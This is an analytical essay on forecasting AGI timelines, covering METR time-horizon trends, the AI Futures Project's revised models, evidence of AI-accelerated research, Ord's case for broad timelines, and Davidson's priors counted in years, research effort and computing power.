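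6. The model then follows the feedback onwards to TED-AI and superintelligence. It runs many times with different inputs, and the spread of results gives a probability distribution for each milestone.

The automated coder must also do the work of the company's whole coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

Once research is fully automated, the pace of progress depends on how quickly research taste improves compared with how quickly good ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the runs, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress could keep accelerating without any more chips. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as intuitive guesses.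 The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the results, for example to allow for unknown mistakes.

### The dispute over a faster-than-exponential curve

The model replaced one that the same group published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Critics objected that the older model's early dates came largely from its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before.

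This kind of curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then infinitely many doublings take only

D/(1 − r)

months. With D at 4 months and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. It does so whether it started at 15 seconds or 15 hours. What AI can do at the start then has little influence on the date, which depends mainly on r, and a few years of noisy data say very little about r.

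The theoretical argument for the assumption starts from the natural meaning of a one-month horizon, which is that an employer should use AI for tasks shorter than a month and hire a person for longer ones. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon in that sense is infinite, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo grants that the change might come as a sudden jump. The argument shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if such AI ever exists, but not that it bends before the automated coder arrives, or how sharply.

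The modellers also reported their own errors in December 2025. Their older model forecast a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. With median inputs, it gave January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on a plain exponential, whereas the new model gave December 2031. The critics were right that the date was fragile, since removing the disputed accelerating curve would have moved it by 20 months, but other changes moved it more than three years further. The older model had left out the diminishing returns to software research and the need for chips to run experiments. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

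The new model kept the accelerating curve. Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential would delay his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. Faster measured growth makes the dispute over the curve's shape less important, because the horizon can reach the threshold soon without further acceleration.

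### Revisions during 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said that programming by AI agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

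By August the project had two other ways to set the threshold, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, and gave most weight to uplift. This was partly a response to the dispute over curves, since small changes in the assumed acceleration could move the date by years.

The largest revision came in November. METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as progress at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast in their group, had put the chance of an acceleration that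 large by November at under 4%.

They then tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
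| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The model gave later dates than those in the first row when its runs also had to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. Another of the simple models came from Davidson, whose prior leaned heavily towards distant dates. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only singularity happens.

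These dates agree closely, but the methods aren't independent, because most rely on information from one company. Much of that information is secret. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can learn from the report that a careful evaluator saw signs of rapid acceleration, but they can't check how strong those signs were.

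The model's failure to predict the estimate is a reason to expect earlier dates, as its authors concluded. It is also a reason to trust the model's new dates less than their narrow spread suggests, because three months earlier the same model had produced a confident forecast that was apparently wrong.

METR has begun to test the effect of AI on research without relying on staff's beliefs about their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot used a single task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI. Repeating it with each new model could produce a trend in uplift that forecasters could extend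 with more confidence than a trend based on surveys.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people circulating METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The tasks can't support that conclusion on their own. They are self-contained, whereas a project that takes a person months usually involves colleagues, changing instructions and unwritten goals. The 27-hour result also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

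Progress may be slower outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on another test, in which systems worked without external tools, but it had too little earlier data to reliably detect it. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so progress on such work may have started later rather than being blocked.

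Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between METR's trend and AI performance on real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. Naam estimated that, at 80% reliability, the trend implied time horizons 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

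If that ratio stayed constant, it would matter less than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Real work would lag METR's tasks by 18 months at the current pace, or by about three years at the older pace. But Naam also reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than those on METR's tasks, and the lag will grow as AI gets closer to AGI.

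Four months is too short to establish a separate trend, and METR had not measured the horizons directly, so Naam compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from a general capability index. Still, this objection weakens a forecast of AGI in the next few years more than the dispute over the shape of METR's curve does. An automated coder might need little beyond the skills that METR measures well, but AGI must also do work on which progress is slower or unmeasured.

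### Why measurement is getting harder

METR also notes in the title of its November report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test can measure a system's horizon accurately only if it includes many tasks the system fails, and the best systems now complete most of the tasks METR can give them. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper bound is 3.6 doublings above the lower bound, or about a year of progress at the current pace.

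Longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them to measure how long they take. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR also noted that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This helps the case for extrapolation, because at the current pace a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by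 only about four months, whereas an error in the doubling time moves the date further with every doubling.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people. These people would finish faster than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured doubling time would be longer than the true one.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the fitting method can produce a shorter horizon for a system that has got better at some tasks and worse at none. This can happen if the system improves only on short tasks, because the fitted curve then becomes steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter task length.

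At the current pace, the best systems will have a time horizon of about 270 hours by late 2027. To measure it in the same way, METR would need people to spend seven working weeks or more on each of many tasks. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027. If so, forecasters would struggle to tell whether the trend was continuing, bending upwards or levelling off, just when these possibilities began to imply very different dates for transformative AI.

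## Whether uncertainty favours late dates or only a wide range

If METR can no longer measure the best systems accurately, forecasters will become less certain about when AGI will arrive. Some people treat such uncertainty as a reason to expect AGI later, while Toby Ord treats it as a reason to plan for both early and late dates.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad timeline rather than a short or long one. Informed people from several fields disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that peers whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be judging the question better, and Ord thinks that belief is too strong.

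Ord adds that most of the experts' distributions are wide. In a collection of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Surveys of AI researchers gave pooled intervals running from years to centuries. He suggests that averaging the curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

Suppose two equally trusted forecasters have medians of 5 and 20 years, and each gives about an 80% chance that the true wait is within a factor of two of their median. Averaging their probability distributions gives a median of 10 years. A single forecaster with that median and the same confidence would give a 1% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 1% chance of a wait of more than 30 years. The average gives 8% and 10%. The disagreement makes both early and late arrival more likely, but it is no reason to move the median.

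Averaging works less well if the experts share a bias. Erdil's median moved about 23 years earlier between 2023 and 2026, so an average that included his 2023 curve would have contained some of his error. The average also depends on whom the forecaster counts as an equal, and Ord offers no rule for that.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, since experts also find that outcome credible. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably last until transformative AI is about to arrive.

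He advises hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who work on AI risk may already have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have built its own chip industry, and the public may feel very differently about AI. Plans that depend on today's politics would then be less useful.

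Late dates also leave time for slow projects, such as founding a research field or finishing a PhD. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth. When someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, he guesses that it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

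One commenter on the essay accepted the wide distribution but argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because work aimed at them has more leverage. The commenter's reasons were that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival is probably more dangerous. The commenter also expected work done for an early date to be more useful if AI came late than work done for a late date would be if AI came early. The commenter gave an even chance of fully automated AI research within five years.

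On Ord's figures, transformative AI is four times as likely to take more than five years as to come sooner. If an hour's work does more than four times as much good in the early case, early arrival should get priority even though it is unlikely. Ord and the commenter can therefore agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. A forecaster should also keep the probability of a date separate from its priority, because the good done by preparing for an early date doesn't make that date more likely.

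### What uncertainty alone does to the dates

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of expecting a long wait. In this distribution the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the true wait is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If m is the median wait, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

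where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and σ (sigma) sets how uncertain the forecaster is. In the table the median is always 10 years and only σ changes.

| σ | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival within 10 years | Wait of more than 30 years | 80% interval | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% | 1% | 5 to 19 years | 11 years |
| 1.0 | 11% | 50% | 14% | 3 to 36 years | 16 years |
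| 1.5 | 21% | 50% | 23% | 1.5 to 68 years | 31 years |

From the first row to the last, the chance of very early arrival rises about as much as the chance of a very long wait. The mean nearly triples because AGI can arrive a century after the median but at most 10 years before it. The chance of having AGI within 10 years is the same in every row, though someone who reports the mean could say that uncertainty has delayed it by 20 years.

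The table holds the median fixed, but a forecaster could instead fix the mean or the mode. If the mean stays at the first row's 11 years, raising σ to 1.5 brings the median forward to less than 4 years. If the mode stays at the first row's value of just under 8 years, the same increase pushes the median out to 74 years.

The last case explains why uncertainty often feels like a reason to expect delay. People usually plan a project by imagining that things go as expected, which gives an estimate close to the mode. Another commenter on Ord's essay described a project whose listed steps add up to four months but which would realistically take six, because the list leaves out delays nobody can name in advance. Unknown problems mostly add time to a forecast built from such a list, but a median from a measured trend or a survey is supposed to include delays already.

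Ord's own distribution is skewed towards late dates even on a logarithmic scale. Counted from 2026, his median is 12 years away, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years, a quarter of the median, to 100 years, more than eight times the median. Disagreement alone would produce this shape only if the experts' own curves had it too.

A forecaster who wants a later median as well as a wider range therefore needs another premise, and a low base rate would be enough. Davidson's prior contains one, but he derives it from the record of research projects. Laplace's rule, the assumption in his framework closest to pure ignorance, makes AGI by 2036 about five times as likely as his central first-trial probability does. The later date thus comes from information about other hard projects, and the argument for it depends on the quality of that information.

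### Unknown shortcuts

The other premise is that the steps nobody has thought of can only add time. The early history of nuclear energy is a standard counterexample. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". With the method he knew, experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit one lithium nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out. The day after the speech, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off the next ones, so experimenters would not have to hit every nucleus separately.

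Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that experts may not see a breakthrough coming even when it is close. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and oversaw the first one in 1942.

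These cases show that the lack of a known route is weak evidence that no short route exists. They don't show how often short routes turn up, because Yudkowsky picked them for their surprising outcomes. Forecasts for fusion power, which also comes from atomic nuclei, have been too optimistic for decades. Szilard's idea was also not enough by itself. In 1933 he did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and nobody discovered the fission of uranium until the end of 1938. The first working reactor came nine years after Rutherford's speech, far sooner than he expected, but people still had several years in which they could have noticed what was coming.

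### Unknown steps in Davidson's models

Davidson tested whether AGI must come later if it requires several breakthroughs instead of one. He treated AGI as a set of separate achievements, which could be abilities (driving, teaching and consulting, for example) or research breakthroughs. Each achievement has its own prior of the kind he uses for AGI as a whole, and AGI arrives when the last one is done. The forecaster learns only that at least one is still missing.

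The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. Davidson finds this more realistic than the simple prior, under which AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the simple prior gives AGI a 25% chance in the first 100 years of research. In the version with two achievements, each needs a 50% chance in the same period to keep that figure. By the end of 2020, after 64 years, each has a 39% chance of being done, so there is a 15% chance that both are. By the end of 2036, the chance for both is 20%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, its chance of arriving by 2036 is the extra 5 points divided by the remaining 85%, or a little over 5%, compared with 4.2% under the simple prior.

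| Achievements that AGI requires | First-trial probability 1/50 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the simple prior) | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The figures are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, and each column starts from a different first-trial probability in the simple prior. They rise with the number of achievements required because extra requirements make success less likely in the first decades, so more of the 25% probability for the century has to come in later ones. After 35 years, the models' yearly chances are within a factor of two of each other.

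Davidson also simulated a sequence in which each step can begin only after the one before it. The yearly chance stays low for longer at the start, and with ten steps it overtakes that of the simple prior after about 50 years. From then on, the two yearly chances again agree within a factor of about two.

These results depend on Davidson's choice to fix the chance of success in the first century, on the grounds that the original first-trial probability already allows for AGI needing several developments. Someone who thinks it doesn't should lower that chance, which would make later dates for AGI more likely. Fixing the chance over 500 years instead, and combining a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with 100 independent achievements, makes AGI in the first century very unlikely. Davidson thinks this view deserves some weight, but sees no good grounds for being confident in it.

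He also assumes nothing about how many steps remain, so the forecast for the next few years depends mostly on the chance that only one is left, as in the earlier example with one to five missing ideas. Someone who can show that several slow steps remain has a good reason to forecast a later date, but is no longer arguing from ignorance.

### Multiplying ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to list the remaining steps. Their paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI roughly as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This definition is stricter than most, because the tasks include physical work. Very capable AI would not count if it cost more than a human or had gaps in its abilities.

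They estimated the chance of each step succeeding by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied these chances together. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if each step is half as likely to fail as they estimated.

| Step | Their estimate | With half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
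| Running the equivalent of one human costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| Delays caused by AI do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 97.5% |
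| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of such AI at 41% by 2100, so they did not think it was impossible or even very distant. Their 0.4% estimate is low mostly because so much would have to go right within twenty years.

The right-hand column shows how sensitive the total is to the estimate for each step. None of its numbers looks extreme, but together they raise the total thirtyfold. A forecaster who won't go above 80% for anything uncertain will never get more than 11% from multiplying ten steps, whatever the subject.

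Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Silver's method allowed Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each of the last two stages, or 25% for both. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Someone who sees a candidate survive four unlikely stages should conclude that the candidate is stronger than they thought, and raise the odds for the next two. Yudkowsky believes people who imagine the early successes in advance rarely raise the later odds enough.

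The effect can be very large when one hidden fact decides every step. If all the beans in a jar are the same colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance that 100 beans drawn from it are all blue is one in three. Multiplying together a one-third chance for each bean gives practically zero, which is wrong because the first bean's colour determines the colour of the others.

The steps to AGI are linked in a similar way. If researchers had found the right algorithms and made them cheap to run, investors would pay for many more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that such factors were "massively correlated", but replied that they had allowed for it. Their 46% probability for the expansion of chip production assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they would otherwise have put it far lower. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so critics have to dispute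 particular numbers. Whether 46% is high enough, given those earlier successes, is a matter of judgement.

One critic noted a separate problem with the last five steps, which cover derailments such as wars and pandemics. If the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in most cases where they do happen, they will happen just before the deadline. That leaves little time for a derailment, yet the paper gives one a 62% chance. The reply was that derailments come earlier and prevent or delay the first five steps. This works if the estimates for those steps assume no derailments. If they already allow for ordinary wars and recessions, the paper counts the same delays twice. But the mistake would not be large, because leaving out the last five steps raises the total only to 1.1%.

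Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman wanted it to work, and before building the model he decided how high the estimate must be for him to sign up. He finds that listing steps makes forecasters think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy.

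Listing the steps an event requires tends to make it look too unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which people who expect AGI soon can make, of listing many routes to an event and so making it look too likely. If a forecaster lists ten routes to AGI, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. That figure may be too high, because slightly generous estimates add up and the routes may all fail for the same reason. With either method, the forecaster still has to judge how far success or failure in one case changes the odds in the others.

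### Which of the ten steps events have overtaken

Nobody has completed all of the first five steps, but parts of the reasoning now look out of date. The step about learning was already doubtful in 2023. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic objected that the paper seemed to give a probability under 10% to learning in parallel, in which a system learns from many streams of experience at once. The critic pointed out that AI companies already trained nearly all their systems that way. They agreed that AI learns much less efficiently than people, but expected it to transform the world long before it caught up, which would make the step unnecessary.

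The expansion of chip production is well under way. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than tripled between late 2024 and October 2026. Revenue also reflects prices, and AI would need far more chips to do most human work, but a probability of 46% now looks low for this step.

The same critic thought that the paper gave too little weight to AI's help with the later steps. If physical work is especially hard to automate, companies will probably automate research first and then use it to develop better robots. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred at Anthropic in November 2026 suggests that the automation of research has begun, at least for software, but it provides no evidence yet about robots.

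Treating both fast learning and chip production as certain raises the paper's total only from 0.4% to 2.2%. Also raising the cost step from 16% to 80% brings it to 11%. The cost step therefore matters most, and it remains uncertain because nobody knows how much computing power an AGI would need. By the estimate of the brain's capacity that Erdil used, one H100 chip can do about as much computation as one brain. AI companies earned a little over $1 an hour from each such chip in early 2025, far below the $25 limit. If an AGI needed a hundred of these chips, it would cost over $100 an hour at the same rate, and the price of computing would have to fall almost fivefold to meet the limit.

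## Whether to count in years, research effort or computing power

Nobody knows how much computing power an AGI would need, but AI companies are working through the possible amounts much faster than they used to. Davidson's calendar-year prior doesn't account for this, so 2026 counts as one more attempt, slightly less likely to succeed than 1957 was. If a forecaster counts attempts by research effort or computing power instead, the same starting assumptions give earlier dates, because both have grown quickly.

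### Counting researcher-years

In one alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one trial. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 therefore counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

The choice follows from a standard economic model of research:

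Ȧ = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier progress makes later work easier if the exponent φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because during the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. A 1% rise in total researcher-years then always raises A by the same percentage. If each such rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% rise in total researcher-years.

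Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate gets the same forecast as before. For the typical rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades, so a year of AI research contained about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a typical year. The 64 failures up to 2020 become about 160, the sixteen years to 2036 become 40, and the earlier formula gives

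40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

compared with 4.2% for calendar years. If AI research had grown by 21% a year the result would be 11%, and at 3% a year it would be 3.2%. If the typical rate is really 8.6%, the 8% falls to about 5%.

Faster growth has a limited effect on the probability that transformative AI will arrive soon, because it increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts. If the growth rate is steady, the probability of arrival by 2036 cannot exceed 20%, however high the rate. For near-term arrival to be much more likely than that, the growth rate itself has to rise, as it did for computing power.

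### Counting computing power

Davidson's other alternative counts each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run so far. He starts from the computation that $1 would have bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought 10¹¹ times as much, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3. Together these made the largest run nearly 18 orders of magnitude bigger than the 1956 starting point.

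He also needs an exchange rate between research and computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, in a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. On his central settings, it then takes about 27 orders of magnitude of growth from the 1956 starting point to give an even chance of AGI. If the largest run has already grown by C orders of magnitude and will grow by D more, the chance of AGI during that further growth is roughly

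D/(27 + C + D)

Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper again by 2036. He combined this with a conservative assumption that the most expensive training run by then would use $100 million of computing, and an aggressive one of $100 billion. The table shows how much the result depends on the exchange rate.

| One doubling of research is worth | AGI by 2036 if the costliest run reaches $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it reaches $100 billion |
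|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling of computing power | 13% | 22% |
| 5 doublings | 7% | 13% |
| 10 doublings | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The middle row averages about 10%. Davidson's central estimate of 15% comes from averaging this model with three others that use estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution. Together the four give 11% on the conservative assumption and 20% on the aggressive one. Two of the added models count failures only from the point when training runs passed 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, so they exclude almost all the failures since 1956. Most of the rise from 10% to 15% comes from that late start rather than from the growth of computing power.

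Some of the growth in inputs may also count twice. If the past projects behind the 1/300 figure succeeded because their own funding and staff grew unusually fast, the calendar-year prior already includes part of the effect of such growth. Davidson says he tried to avoid this.

### How training runs have grown since 2020

The conservative assumption was far too low. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive training run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate they would reach $100 billion around 2030 or 2031, at least five years earlier than Davidson's aggressive assumption requires.

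The comparison is even starker in computing power. Davidson's conservative case implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. So by the time Grok 4 came out in 2025, companies had already covered almost all the growth that the conservative case allowed for the sixteen years to 2036.

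For someone forecasting from 2020, this moves the estimate from 15% towards 20%. But a forecaster at the end of 2026 must also count those larger runs as failures. The largest run has grown by about 21 orders of magnitude since 1956. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow by another seven by the end of 2036, and the formula gives 7/(27 + 21 + 7), or about 13%. The calendar-year prior gives 2.6% for the same ten years.

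However, the largest training run is an imperfect measure of effort. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so by Davidson's definition GPT-5 was not an attempt at AGI. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, since its research spending on computing was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, gives figures on Anthropic's training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

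Davidson would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, but found it harder to measure. That total may be growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training run, which grows fivefold a year. OpenAI's projected spending rose 1.8-fold in a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

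### Shulman's argument and biological anchors

Carl Shulman uses the same idea without Davidson's first-trial probability. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he started with the range of computing power that AGI might need. At the lower end, nobody should have expected to build AGI with the computation in a minute of a fruit fly's life, which is about what early AI researchers had. At the upper end, AGI should not need more computation than a brute-force rerun of evolution, with a few obvious savings. Someone who knows nothing else might spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between.

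The date then depends on how fast developers move through that range. According to Shulman, a little over half of the growth in AI computing power since 1952 came before 2010 and the rest took little more than a decade, so recent growth was about four times as fast. Shulman expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining range in the next ten years or so. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly across the range should then put about half of the probability of ever building AGI into those years. Shulman saw the rapid improvement of language models as further support.

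Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was an earlier and more detailed version of this approach. According to Epoch AI, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI from several biological quantities, including the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, the computation evolution used to produce the brain, and the number of adjustable values in the brain or the genome. The estimates ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. She weighted them to get a probability distribution, then forecast when a company could afford each amount, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and greater willingness to spend.

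Cotra's report had a median of 2052, though she has since moved her dates earlier. It gave a 47% chance by 2050, compared with 11% under Davidson's prior. When Epoch AI's staff weighted the models, they gave Cotra's half of the total weight and Davidson's 28%.

One of Davidson's own models is a simple version of the even spread. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ operations and 10⁴¹, his figure for evolution, and leaves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more. Starting from 2020, the model gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 on the conservative spending assumption and 29% on the aggressive one. Grok 4's training compute is about 14 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would cover seven of them, or about half, which agrees with Shulman's figure. After allowing for the 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹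 operations, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 36%.

The even spread has an upper limit, so each order of magnitude that fails leaves fewer at which AGI could arrive, and the next becomes more likely to succeed. Davidson's main prior has no upper limit, and each failure is instead a reason to think AGI is harder. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that evolution sets a usable limit. Evolution shows that some process of that size can produce general intelligence, but not that AI researchers know how to build such a process.

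Benson-Tilsen objects that original thinking about intelligence, which he considers a necessary input, has grown much less than computing power. Someone who thinks research matters much more than computing power would use the bottom row of the exchange-rate table, or an even more extreme rate. If the relevant research has grown by only 3% a year, Davidson's researcher-year count gives a probability of 3.2% by 2036, lower than the calendar-year figure. Shulman's argument still holds if computing power can partly replace original ideas, for example by letting ordinary researchers try many more ideas.

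Measuring progress in computing power doesn't have to imply early dates either. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu count the major abilities that AI gained over nine or ten orders of magnitude of computing power and ask how many more it still needs. If many remain, even fast growth in computing power will take a long time to produce them.

### What happens when computing power grows more slowly

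If rapid growth in computing power makes AGI more likely in these years, slower growth would make it less likely in later ones. The current rate cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only if training runs last longer or use a larger share of existing chips.

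Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI warns that runs could stop getting longer around 2027. A very long run stops being worthwhile when a company could start later, with better chips and software, and still finish with a better model. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to roughly threefold, unless companies added chips faster.

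The largest AI companies can also keep growing faster than the industry by taking a bigger share of its chips. Epoch AI expects that this could run out within a few years, and their growth would then depend much more directly on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production to compensate would require dramatic changes in the economy.

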